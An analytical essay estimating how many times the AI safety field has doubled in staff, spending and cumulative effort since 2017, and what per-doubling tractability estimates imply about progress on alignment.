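Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argued that solvability, which he calls tractability, varies less between problems than people tend to assume. The 80,000 Hours rubric allows it to vary by a factor of 10,000, but Kwa thought it usually varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 among the problems people spend time analysing. His main argument leads to a factor of 100.

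Kwa started from a baseline of a 10% chance of solving a problem with one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling. If returns are logarithmic, it would take about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in resources, to reach a 10% chance. Kwa believed that most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. He thought that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproven when he wrote. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and people rarely find such an easy problem that is also important and neglected. Most problems should therefore have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved per doubling.

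Wiblin's estimate is at the bottom of this range. It implies that increasing annual AI safety spending from $10 million to $10 billion would remove only about a tenth of the risk. Anyone who accepts logarithmic returns but thinks that $10 billion a year would achieve much more than this would need a figure higher than 1%.

Cotton-Barratt's test for serious ignorance about a problem's difficulty sets an upper limit of about 9% on the chance that the next doubling solves the problem. Kwa's baseline is slightly above this limit, so for a problem as poorly understood as alignment, the baseline looks more like an upper bound than a typical value. Together, the two arguments suggest a chance between about 1% and 9%, if alignment is solvable and returns are logarithmic.

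Kwa allowed that a problem can be much less tractable if the laws of physics forbid a solution, returns depart strongly from a logarithm, or nobody has a plan of attack. He quoted the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Some people think the same of alignment. A commenter on Kwa's post cited Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had described the institute as seeing no promising angle of attack on the core of the problem. Someone who agrees with MIRI could reasonably put the figure well below 1%.

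Other commenters argued about whether anyone should go that low. One said that a high school student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it probably has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, even if it looks very hard, because there might be a trick. Another replied that the chance could well be below 1% if the student has tried every tool they know and can't get hints or learn new material. One participant kept changing their mind on the question, but found it less plausible that alignment researchers would get stuck in this way, because an entire academic subfield was working on the problem.

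The thread also contains a rough estimate that 100,000 hours of work had already gone into alignment, based on twenty researchers working 20 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for five years. The researchers had not agreed on a solution. On a scale of mathematical problems in the same thread, a question far ahead of its time would need this much effort. But failure after 100,000 hours rules out only the easier possibilities, and is little evidence of whether the solution will take 200,000 hours or 200 million.

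One reader asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion. The objection is partly right, as another commenter's formula helps to show:

tractability = *u*′(*R*) × *R* / *u*_total

Here *R* is the amount of resources already going into the problem, *u*′(*R*) is the value of one more unit, and *u*_total is the value of solving the whole problem. If returns are logarithmic, *u*′(*R*) is some constant *c* divided by *R*, so *R* cancels and tractability is *c*/*u*_total. The percentage therefore stays the same as a field grows. Kwa's view that *c*/*u*_total should be similar for malaria and for alignment doesn't follow from this derivation and relied on his intuition about what a thousandfold increase in resources could achieve.

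Under the formula, the percentage also depends on how people define the problem. One commenter imagined a researcher who will solve alignment after 20 years, and compared "solve alignment" with "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow". The researcher's work today is the same under both definitions, but it is a tiny share of the larger problem and nearly all of the smaller one. Another commenter suspected that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but not hopelessly large, which would make their percentages look more alike. For AI safety, 1% of "the risk of catastrophe from AI" and 1% of "the technical problem of alignment" may be very different amounts of progress.

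### The 5–10% estimates

The higher figures for AI safety in particular came later. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by the student Hazem Hassan, took the idea of a relative risk reduction per doubling from the comments on Jordan Taylor's 2022 career estimate. A commenter had suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of the field's cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, and mentioned a 5–10% reduction per doubling. Quality-adjusted effort counts a year of work by a productive researcher more than a year by an unproductive one.

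The commenter only supposed the figure, writing that if another doubling of effort reduced risk by 5–10%, the results would be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller. If a doubling takes *N* more researchers, each accounts for between 5%/*N* and 10%/*N*. Taylor had divided a 10% chance of success equally among the researchers, which gives 10%/*N* each. The commenter gave no other reason for choosing 5–10%, so the comment is weak evidence that they believed it.

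Hassan's calculator uses a default of 5% of the risk removed per doubling of the field's total work. Hassan assumes that the whole field will supply about 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years, and that a student graduating in 2029 will have about 3.6 years to work before AGI arrives. New researchers count for only 0.3 of an average researcher in their first two years, so the student supplies about 1.7 quality-adjusted years. This increases the total by about 0.011%, or roughly one six-thousandth of a doubling, and so removes about 0.0008% of the risk.

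Hassan concluded that whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points depends almost entirely on the assumed percentage. In a reply to a comment, however, Hassan described the assumption as 7% per doubling of staff, which differs from the rest of the post in both the percentage and the kind of doubling. The post also reports that lowering the assumption to 3% reduces the value of a career from the equivalent of about $5 million a year in donations to $1 million. Because one career is such a small addition to the field, its value should be almost proportional to the percentage and fall only to about $3 million.

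On May 18, 2026, Hassan added a correction notice to the post, which had attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety a 0.75% estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A member of the group had pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, and that an AGI forecast the post dated to January 2026 did not exist. Hassan did not know where the 0.75% came from, but had used the AI model Claude to find sources and probably had not checked the number. Hassan warned that other numbers in the post are likely to be wrong too, and endorsed it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

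These errors do not affect the 5% figure, which Hassan did take from the comment thread, but they do affect how large a reduction in risk it represents. Cutting a 0.75% risk by 5% lowers it by less than 0.04 percentage points, whereas cutting a 25% risk by 5% lowers it by 1.25 points, 33 times as much. The Samotsvety member later wrote that the calculator's other defaults looked reasonable, but had not checked all of the sources.

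All of these estimates assume that more safety research reduces the risk. In the comments on Hassan's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, argued that the hard part is doing any good at all, because even useless work does harm by distracting people. Michael Dickens, who writes about how to compare causes, believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise, and so had been harmful. Hassan suggested modelling the possibility of harm as a 90% chance that each doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. The expected reduction would then be 8%, so the objection would hardly change the result.

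Others would put the chance of harm much higher. A commenter on Kwa's post reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants in AI governance, found almost all of the interventions he examined as likely to do net harm as net good. If that were true of the whole field, and the harms were as large as the benefits, the expected reduction per doubling would be zero. Muehlhauser was talking about governance, and alignment research may be safer, but Dickens's objection also applies to technical work.

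Of the figures in the table, only Wiblin's 1% both dates from 2013–2018 and refers specifically to AI safety.

| Source | Percentage per doubling | What doubles | What the percentage measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | 10–100% for easy problems, 1% for slow ones | Resources intended to solve the problem | Share of any problem solved | Illustration of the scoring system |
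| Wiblin, 2017 | About 1% | Effort on AI safety, about $10 million a year | Relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe | Judgement after interviews |
| Global Priorities Project's calculator | Chosen by the user | Eventual size of the research community | Share of bad scenarios averted | The user's judgement |
| Kwa, 2022 | 10% as a baseline, usually 1–100% | Resources for any problem | Expected share of the problem solved | Logarithmic returns and intuitions about hard problems |
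| Comment on Taylor's estimate, 2022 | 5–10% | Cumulative, quality-adjusted effort | Relative reduction in risk | A supposition for comparison with Taylor's result |
| Hassan, 2026 | 5% by default | Cumulative research effort | Relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe | The 2022 comment |

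## How many times the field has doubled

Wiblin's baseline for 2017 was fewer than 100 people and $9 million of spending. Spending was $3 million in 2015, so it had doubled about 1.6 times in the two years before he put solvability at 1%. The doublings since then are hard to count because comparable later figures are hard to find. People, money and cumulative effort have grown at very different rates, so the count ranges from about two to about seven, depending on the measure.

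### People

Stephen McAleese has made two detailed estimates of the field's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. In 2022 he estimated that 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and 100 on everything else. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he drew up new lists of organisations and estimated about 600 technical FTEs and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. He made intuitive guesses after looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

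Growing from 100 people to 1,100 takes 3.5 doublings. Two came between 2017 and 2022, and the other 1.5 came in the next three years, when the number of people outside technical research grew fivefold. Wiblin's figure of 100 was an upper limit, so the field may have doubled more than 3.5 times. If it had only 70 people in 2017, it has doubled four times.

Some of the measured growth since 2022 may come from better searching, because McAleese included more organisations in his second count. A reader noticed that his estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 to more than 100. The reader reasoned that the latest count probably misses many people too, and that the true number could be 50–100% higher. That would add between 0.6 and 1 doubling, unless Wiblin's count missed people in the same proportion.

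McAleese also changed his assumption about how organisations grow. In 2022 he assumed that an organisation starts with one person and adds staff at a steady rate. In 2025 he instead gave each organisation its present staff for every year of its existence. He estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety researchers, so under this assumption it had 30 in 2010, the year it started. A reader who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide were then researching existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure for that year, about 50, was too high.

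The 2017 baseline depends heavily on how staff numbers are assumed to have changed. If the organisations in his 2025 tables that existed by 2017 never changed in size, they had 224 people in total that year, which implies 2.3 doublings by 2025. If they grew steadily from one person each, they had about 71, which implies 3.9 doublings. Wiblin's estimate of fewer than 100 people fits the steady-growth figure much better.

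The exponential curve that McAleese fitted to technical staff has the same weakness. It rises by 21% a year, which gives only 4.6-fold growth, or 2.2 doublings, between 2017 and 2025. Growth from the reader's figure of 30 people in 2015 to the 604 technical staff McAleese counted in 2025 is 4.3 doublings. But that period is two years longer, and the definition may also have widened, since the 604 include people who work on AI security and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

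McAleese's figures for the large AI companies look low. He listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, along with 20 governance staff at the last two. He said he had included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that he could be underestimating them. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's summary, *Safety's rounding error*.

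Replacing McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 raises the total to about 1,370 people and increases the number of doublings from 3.5 to 3.8. The two counts probably cover different jobs. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200, thirteen times McAleese's figure for its technical team, and notes that Olson's count doesn't define "safety role". The term could include alignment research, policy work and the moderation of harmful content.

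McAleese's count probably also misses Chinese researchers. The only technical group on his list that is obviously based in China is a group of ten at Peking University. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, one of the organisations on McAleese's governance list, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and ten people are unlikely to have written most of them. Some of his other entries are too high. He counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI.

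Longterm Wiki's page *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a much larger estimate of 2,000–3,500 full-time workers, more than half of them students, postdocs and others early in their careers. That would be 4.3 to 5.1 doublings since 2017. The evidence for this estimate is thin. An AI model that checked a citation for the page rated the figure only partly supported. The cited source mentions a few thousand people working on major AI risks, some of whom work on risks other than power-seeking AI.

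McAleese's two totals imply growth of 40% a year. If that rate continued, the field had about 1,500 people in 2026 and had doubled 3.9 times. Even large errors in these headcounts have a limited effect on the number of doublings, because missing half of today's researchers would add only one.

### Money

Spending has grown much faster than staff. The 2020 figures below come from *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, and the figures for other years come from 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026).

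| Year | Annual spending on AI safety | Doublings since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About $9 million | 0 |
| 2020 | About $50 million | 2.5 |
| 2025 | Over $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone | 5.5 |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion planned by Coefficient Giving alone | 6.8 |

Annual spending passed $100 million, which is 3.5 doublings, between 2020 and 2025. The last two rows are minimums because they leave out every funder except Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic funding through 2024. If it still supplies at least half, the 2026 total should be at most about twice what it gives, which would add at most one doubling.

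These figures also count only donations. McAleese's tables include 135 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about an eighth of his total. None of the three existed in 2017. Their budgets and the AI companies' own safety spending would raise the spending total further. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the 2,000–3,500 people it counts cost between $550 million and $1.3 billion a year across all employers. That is 5.9 to 7.2 doublings from $9 million, so counting the cost of the whole workforce gives a result similar to counting donations.

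Spending has doubled about 5.5 times and staff about 3.5 times because the field now spends far more per person. In 2017, $9 million for 100 people worked out to $90,000 each. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's $400 million for McAleese's 1,100 people worked out to about $360,000 each. This fourfold rise is two doublings, which accounts for the whole difference. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the non-profit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. That is four times what the whole field spent in 2017, although the grant may cover several years. McAleese counted only ten people at Redwood.

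How much extra research this money buys depends on what it is spent on. Computing power for experiments adds to research effort, but higher salaries may not, if funders have to pay more for the same people because AI companies also want to hire them. General inflation has also reduced the value of a dollar since 2017, which lowers the number of doublings by roughly 0.4. A grant that pays for three years of work appears in the figures for only one year.

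Funders may also be unable to spend the money as fast as they would like. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Several large funders told 80,000 Hours that a shortage of grantmakers limits how much they give.

Much more money may be on the way. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If a tenth of Berger's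 $40 billion went to AI safety, annual spending on the field would double twice more from its 2026 level. But pledged money adds no effort until it is spent, and none of this money can explain progress up to now.

### Cumulative effort

Cotton-Barratt's formulas use cumulative effort, which can be estimated from headcounts of 100 people in 2017, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If the growth rate was constant between those years and all staff are counted as researchers, the field supplied about 3,700 researcher-years from 2018 to 2025.

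The result also depends on how much work people had done by the end of 2017, which nobody recorded. If the field grew steadily from 30 people in 2015 to 100 in 2017, it did about 185 researcher-years of work in those three years. Earlier work came from a few small groups. Wiblin writes that one of the largest, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, grew from 5 to 16 staff between 2011 and 2015. That is about 50 researcher-years, some of them spent on other risks. A total of 300 researcher-years by the end of 2017 therefore seems reasonable, but the true figure could be half or twice that.

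| Researcher-years by the end of 2017 | Researcher-years by the end of 2025 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3,800 | 4.7 |
| 300 | 4,000 | 3.7 |
| 600 | 4,300 | 2.8 |

The middle row is close to the 3.5 doublings in annual staff, as expected when a field grows at a fairly steady rate. The estimate depends more on the starting total than on recent headcounts. Halving the starting total adds almost one doubling, while raising the 2025 staff from 1,100 to 2,200 adds only half a doubling. If the growth continues through 2026, the middle row rises to 4.2.

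A stricter definition of alignment research would make these totals much smaller. In 2022, a commenter on Kwa's post estimated a total of 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, whereas the interpolation above gives about 1,500 researcher-years by the end of that year. The commenter counted only twenty researchers, while McAleese included everyone from interpretability researchers to campaigners. It is unclear how many times the narrower group has doubled, and it may have grown much less than the field as a whole.

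Cumulative spending has grown even more. If donors had given $30 million by the end of 2017, including $17 million from 2015 to 2017, interpolating between the annual figures in the table gives a total of about $1.2 billion by the end of 2025, or 5.3 doublings. 80,000 Hours guesses that all philanthropic funding for AI safety came to less than $5 billion by mid-2026, which would be fewer than 7.4 doublings from the same $30 million.

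### Quality and commercial work

A headcount gives a leading researcher and a new graduate the same weight. This doesn't affect the number of doublings if the mix of people stays the same. Wiblin wrote that around half the staff of a research organisation do essential jobs other than research, such as personnel management and communications. Leaving them out would halve the headcount in both 2017 and 2025, so the field would still have doubled 3.5 times.

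The field was growing fast in both 2017 and 2025, so it had many beginners in both years. If nobody left, about 70% of the people in the field in 2017 had joined in the previous two years, compared with about half in 2025. Counting these beginners as 0.3 of a researcher, as Hassan's calculator does, and everyone else as 1 gives 3.8 doublings instead of 3.5.

A change in talent would matter more. If the average researcher in 2025 were half as able as the average researcher in 2017, the count would fall by one doubling. Average ability could have fallen if the most talented and committed people joined first, but a larger field with better pay can also attract able people who would once have gone elsewhere. The adjustment should cover only the researchers' ability. Lowering it further because the remaining problems are harder would count diminishing returns twice, since the logarithm already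 allows for them.

Commercial work is harder to classify, because whether effort is direct depends on the intention behind it, and a company's intentions are hard to separate. A team that trains a chatbot to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes a better product, and may also learn how to control more advanced systems. The purely commercial part of this work is indirect, so 80,000 Hours would adjust the solvability score to account for it instead of adding it to the total.

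That adjustment makes sense if the amount of indirect work stays about the same. But chatbots have grown from a minor business in 2017 to a huge one, so commercial work on controlling AI systems has probably grown enormously. If a tenth of the 11,000 employees at the four companies in Olson's column do work that also makes AI safer, they would roughly match the number of people in McAleese's whole field. Including them would bring the count to about 4.5 doublings. *Safety Spending at Scale* also lists 2,000–5,000 people working on adjacent problems, whom its main estimate excludes. Adding the top of that range to the top of its main estimate gives 8,500 people, or 6.4 doublings.

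Leaving out commercial work also makes the percentages harder to test. If commercial work has made AI systems better behaved, the improvement will be included in the evidence of progress without the effort that produced it being counted, so the doublings of direct effort will seem to have achieved more than they did.

*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the field's money is now going into elections. Wiblin's $9 million was not limited to research, so campaign spending should be counted when using his estimate of the overall risk. It should not count as effort on the technical problem of alignment, except where it leads to more research. The same applies to most of the 500 people on McAleese's non-technical list. For technical staff alone, McAleese's tables give 3.8 doublings from 2017 to 2025 if each organisation grew steadily from one person,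 so separating the two kinds of work makes little difference to the number of doublings.

### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now do some alignment research, which headcounts and grant totals do not measure well. If agents doubled every researcher's output, annual effort would double once more. Cumulative effort would rise less because it includes work already finished. Doubling everyone's output in 2026 alone would add a little over a third of a doubling to the cumulative total.

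How much agents add depends on which parts of research they can do. Suppose they make half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. The researcher then needs 55% of the original time for the same work, so output rises by a factor of 1.8, or 0.9 of a doubling. Even if agents did their half instantly, output would only double, because the other half would take as long as before.

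An AI model's general ability may also be a poor guide to how much it adds to this field. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in the November newsletter *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

The speed of AI agents helps less if they choose their projects badly, because most of the extra experiments may be unimportant. People can still choose the projects and have agents carry them out, and then the calculation above applies. It seems fair to add something for AI labour in 2026, probably less than one doubling, and very little for earlier years.

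### A low, a middle and a high count

| Count | Doublings since 2017 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About 2 | McAleese's fitted growth of 21% a year in technical staff, to 2025 |
| Middle | About 3.5 | Annual staff from 100 to 1,100, to 2025 |
| High | About 7 | Annual spending from $9 million to over $1 billion, to 2026 |

The low count is probably too low, because it relies on an assumption about early staffing that McAleese accepted was inaccurate. The count would be more accurate if the average researcher had become much less able, or if most new staff worked on problems that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

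The middle count has the best support. Counting doublings of cumulative effort gives almost the same result (3.7), and so does using Olson's figures for the AI companies instead of McAleese's. Growth in 2026 would bring the middle count to about four.

The high count overstates the growth in research because much of the extra money has gone to higher spending per person. But Wiblin scored the field by its annual funding, so the high count fits a literal reading of his 1%. The 5–10% estimates refer to cumulative, quality-adjusted effort, so the middle count suits them better.

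## What the estimates implied after that growth

If each doubling solves a share *s* of whatever remains of the problem, then after *n* doublings

share solved = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

The formula also works for fractions of a doubling. If each doubling solves 10% of the remaining problem, 3.5 doublings leave 0.9^3.5 of it, or about 69%, so researchers would have solved about 31%. The table gives the results for the low, middle and high counts of the field's growth since 2017.

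| Solved per doubling | After 2 doublings | After 3.5 doublings | After 7 doublings | After 7 doublings, by simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 7% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 16.4% | 30.2% | 35% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 30.8% | 52.2% | 70% |

The last column adds the percentages instead of compounding them. The definition of solvability implies compounding, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes doubling effort on a slow problem as solving "an additional 1%", which sounds like addition.

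If each doubling solves 1% of the remaining problem rather than 1% of the original, the total after seven doublings is only 0.2 percentage points lower. At 10% per doubling, the total is 18 points lower. The seventh doubling then solves a tenth of the remaining 53%, which is about 5% of the original problem, but simple addition counts it as 10%.

Wiblin's 1% estimate fits best with the table's high count, which implies that about 7% of the risk has gone. The 5–10% range fits best with the middle count, which implies 16–31%. With these pairings, the 5% estimate predicts a little over twice as much progress as the 1% estimate. If both used the same count, it would predict about five times as much.

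The 5–10% range dates from 2022, and staff numbers have doubled only about 1.5 times since then. This implies that researchers have solved 7–14% of what remained in 2022. Applying the range to the whole period since 2017 assumes that the percentage was the same before 2022.

### How far the 1% figure stretches

Growing from 100 people to 10 million would take 16.6 doublings. If each doubling solved 1% of the problem, the total solved would be about 15% if the gains compound, or 17% if they add. Applying the 1% figure over that whole range therefore implies that a field 100,000 times as large as in 2017 would leave more than four-fifths of the risk in place. The 80,000 Hours scale for scoring how crowded a problem is stops at 1 million full-time staff. At the same rate, a field of that size would have solved only about 12% of the problem.

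Wiblin's optimism about the technical challenge makes it unlikely that he had 10 million people in mind.

Wiblin wrote only of "a doubling of effort", which suggests a narrower claim. Read strictly, his estimate covered growth from about $10 million a year to $20 million, or from 100 people to 200. If growth was steady between the known figures, spending reached that level in about 2018 and staff did by 2020. The estimate does not directly cover any growth after that.

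Extending the estimates to the larger field requires the separate claim that returns are logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt proposed the log-uniform distribution only as a model of "local behaviour", pointing out that it cannot hold everywhere because the total probability would then exceed 100%. For fields with many problems, he expected logarithmic returns "over a reasonable range".

He did not say how wide a reasonable range is, but his fusion example, in another essay of the series, went up to 10,000 times the effort so far, or about 13 doublings. AI safety has grown about elevenfold in staff (3.5 doublings) and more than a hundredfold in spending (about seven), well within the range he was willing to consider. It seems fair to apply the 1% figure to either. Applying it to 16.6 doublings goes further than anything written by the people who proposed it.

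### What one more person adds

With logarithmic returns, each additional person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field. If each doubling of the field solves 1% of the remaining problem, a recruit to a field of 100 solves about 0.0145% of it, and a recruit to a field of 1,100 solves about 0.0013%, an elevenfold drop.

If each doubling solves 10% of the remaining problem, the share of the remaining problem that the recruit solves also falls elevenfold, from about 0.15% to 0.014%. But less of the problem remains, so the recruit's contribution as a share of the original problem falls almost sixteenfold. With Wiblin's 2017 scores for scale and solvability, one person's chance of averting a catastrophe falls from one in 316,000 to about one in 3.5 million.

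The fall is much larger if effort is measured in money. When a problem receives several kinds of resources, 80,000 Hours uses whichever kind gives the lowest neglectedness score, because that kind will make up most of the total. A field with 1,100 people scores just under 6, but one that spends $1 billion a year scores 4. AI safety scored 8 in 2017. A four-point drop means that another unit of effort does a hundredth as much good, which would reduce one person's chance to about one in 32 million.

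The headcount is probably a better guide for someone deciding whether to become a researcher, since much of the growth in spending came from higher spending per person. Total spending is the better guide for a donor. If returns to spending are logarithmic, another dollar in 2026 achieves less than a hundredth of what it achieved in 2017.

The field may still be too small even if each doubling solves only a small percentage of the problem. If growing from 100 to 200 people had been certain to solve the whole problem, nobody would have been needed after the 200th person. At 1% per doubling, almost all of the problem remains when the thousandth person joins. That person contributes about a tenth as much as the hundredth did, but if the remaining risk is serious enough, the contribution may still be worth far more than it costs.

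### If the problem is all-or-nothing

If alignment is a single problem that will be solved all at once, the percentages are chances of success, and the main evidence is that researchers have not found the solution yet. The table gives the probability, under each estimate, that they would not have found it by now.

| Chance of success per doubling | No solution after 3.5 doublings | No solution after 7 doublings |
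|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 93% |
| 5%, compounding | 84% | 70% |
| 10%, compounding | 69% | 48% |
| 10%, adding | 65% | 30% |

The lack of a solution after 3.5 doublings was 97% likely at 1% per doubling and 69% likely at 10%, so it favours the lower estimate by 1.4 to 1. If the percentages are added instead of compounded, the ratio is 1.5 to 1. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely in 2017 should now give the lower one a probability of about 58–60%.

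Even the high count of seven doublings favours the lower figure by only about 2 to 1 with compounding and 3 to 1 with addition. This would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 66% with compounding, or to 76% with addition. For the ratio to reach 10 to 1 with compounding, the field would have to double 24 times without success, growing from 100 people to nearly two billion. With addition, it would have to double about nine times, to roughly 55,000 people.

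The lack of a solution is even less useful for distinguishing the 1% estimate from zero. Someone who thought alignment was impossible would have been certain the field would not solve it, and someone who believed the 1% estimate would have been 97% sure, so the likelihood ratio is 1.04 to 1.

These ratios assume that people would recognise a solution if they found one. Cotton-Barratt made this an explicit condition for learning from failure. It is easy to meet for a mathematical proof or a fusion reactor, but a method that aligns today's AI systems might fail on much more capable ones, and the decisive test could be too dangerous to run. If researchers would recognise a true solution only half the time, the ratio after 3.5 doublings falls from 1.4 to about 1.2.

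However, researchers usually know more than just that they have not succeeded. Wiblin suggested that alignment might require "a series of insights that naturally come one after another". Researchers could find some of them early and then complete the solution "in a rush" once they knew what advanced AI would look like. If so, the number of insights found would be evidence of progress before there was a solution, although nobody could say how many more were needed.

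The field could have made a lot of progress that isn't visible yet. Suppose alignment will take 10,000 researcher-years and every year of work counts equally. The field had done about 300 by the end of 2017 and about 4,000 by the end of 2025. If it stays at 1,100 people, it will finish in 2031. If it had stayed at 100 people from 2017 onwards, it would have finished in 2114. The growth would have brought the solution forward by more than 80 years, even though there would still be no solution in 2025.

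*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes two ways to measure what percentage of a problem has been solved, and they give different answers in this example. The first compares the logarithm of the effort so far with the logarithm of the effort needed. By that measure, counting from 2017, the field has completed 3.7 of the 5.1 doublings it needs, or nearly three-quarters. The second measures how much of the achievable benefit people have received, which is zero until the work is finished.

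In a comment on the same essay, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often brings the solution sooner, and less often determines whether the problem is ever solved. He made an exception for problems with a deadline. Alignment is probably one of these, since a solution that arrives after a catastrophe is useless. In the example, the growth makes a large difference to the outcome if dangerous AI arrives in 2040, but none if it arrives in 2030.

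### If progress is gradual

Gradual progress would be easier to see if the percentage is large enough. The table starts from a risk of 5%, the median estimate in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers cited in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, and shows the risk that would remain if only the amount of safety work had changed.

| Relative reduction per doubling | Risk after 3.5 doublings | Risk after 7 doublings |
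|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |

No survey could reliably detect a fall from 5% to 4.8%, because people tend to choose round numbers when asked for the probability of a catastrophe. Even the fall to 3.5% would be hard to detect. The mean answer in the same survey was about 9%, so using the mean instead of the median changes the result more than 3.5 doublings at 10% each would.

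Even a crude measure of progress would be much more informative than the lack of a complete solution. No index exists of the share of alignment that researchers have solved, but suppose there were one with a typical error of ten percentage points. A reading of 3.5%, exactly what the 1% estimate predicts, would favour that estimate over the 10% estimate by about 40 to 1, because the 10% estimate predicts a reading of about 31% and an error of 27 points would be rare.

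The index would be less informative if the 1% was an average of very different possibilities. Wiblin wrote that progress on the problem "may be fast, or slow". Someone might have thought there was a 10% chance that each doubling would solve 10% of the remaining problem, and a 90% chance that research would achieve nothing. The expected gain from the next doubling would be 1%. After 3.5 doublings, researchers would have solved either 31% of the problem or, more likely, none of it. Evidence of no progress wouldn't contradict this person's estimate, but it should make them less optimistic about the next doubling.

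Progress on alignment could also be partly gradual and partly dependent on a breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt suggested that a hybrid model might be best for a field in which one discovery matters far more than the others. Suppose half the value comes from many small improvements and half from a single discovery, and each doubling solves 10% of what remains of the first half and gives a 10% chance of making the discovery. After 3.5 doublings, there would be a 69% chance that researchers had solved only 15% of the whole problem and a 31% chance that they had solved 65%. Visible progress of 15% would therefore be compatible with the 10% estimate, even though the average outcome is still the 31% that the formula predicts.

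### The missing comparison

The estimates compare today's risk with what it would have been if the field had not grown. Nobody can observe the latter, so even an exact measurement of today's risk would not be enough to test them.

If the risk is now 10%, for example, someone who believes the 1% estimate should think it would have been 10.4% without the last 3.5 doublings, while someone who believes the 10% estimate should think it would have been 14.5%. For seven doublings, the figures are 10.7% and 20.9%. Both people agree on the present risk and differ only about what it would have been without the doublings, so measuring the present risk more precisely would not settle their disagreement.

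Changes in published risk estimates show the same problem. Wiblin put the risk at 1–10% in 2017, and *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put it at around 10% in 2022. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of Wiblin's range is about 3%, so the estimate roughly tripled while the field's staff quadrupled. If each doubling of staff cut the risk by 10%, that growth should have cut it by 19%.

This doesn't show that safety research failed or made things worse. AI improved quickly over those five years, and different people wrote the two profiles. The published figures are equally consistent with safety work cutting the risk by 19% while everything else multiplied it by 3.9, and with safety work cutting it by 2% while everything else multiplied it by 3.2.

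A risk estimate may also account for future safety work, as in the Global Priorities Project's calculator. If a forecaster did this in 2017 and correctly predicted the field's growth, that growth gave them no reason to lower their estimate later.

Only unexpected growth should change such a forecast. Suppose the forecaster put the risk at 5% and expected two doublings by 2025, but the field doubled 3.5 times. The extra 1.5 doublings would lower the estimate to 4.3% if each doubling cut the risk by 10%, or to 4.9% if each cut it by 1%. It is unclear whether Wiblin's "existing risk" already allowed for expected growth. He knew the field was growing quickly, but 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had no general method for dealing with problems that will receive much more effort in the future.

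People have to imagine what would have happened without the growth in AI safety research, including how much of the same alignment work AI companies would have done for commercial reasons. There is no control group to show this, as there is in a drug trial.

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* includes a career calculator, which assumes that 30% of a new researcher's contribution is additional and that someone equally good would have done the rest anyway. The paper found no measurements to support this figure and doubted that anyone could ever make them. The additional share is harder to estimate for an entire field, because the companies, funders and governments around it would all have behaved differently without it.

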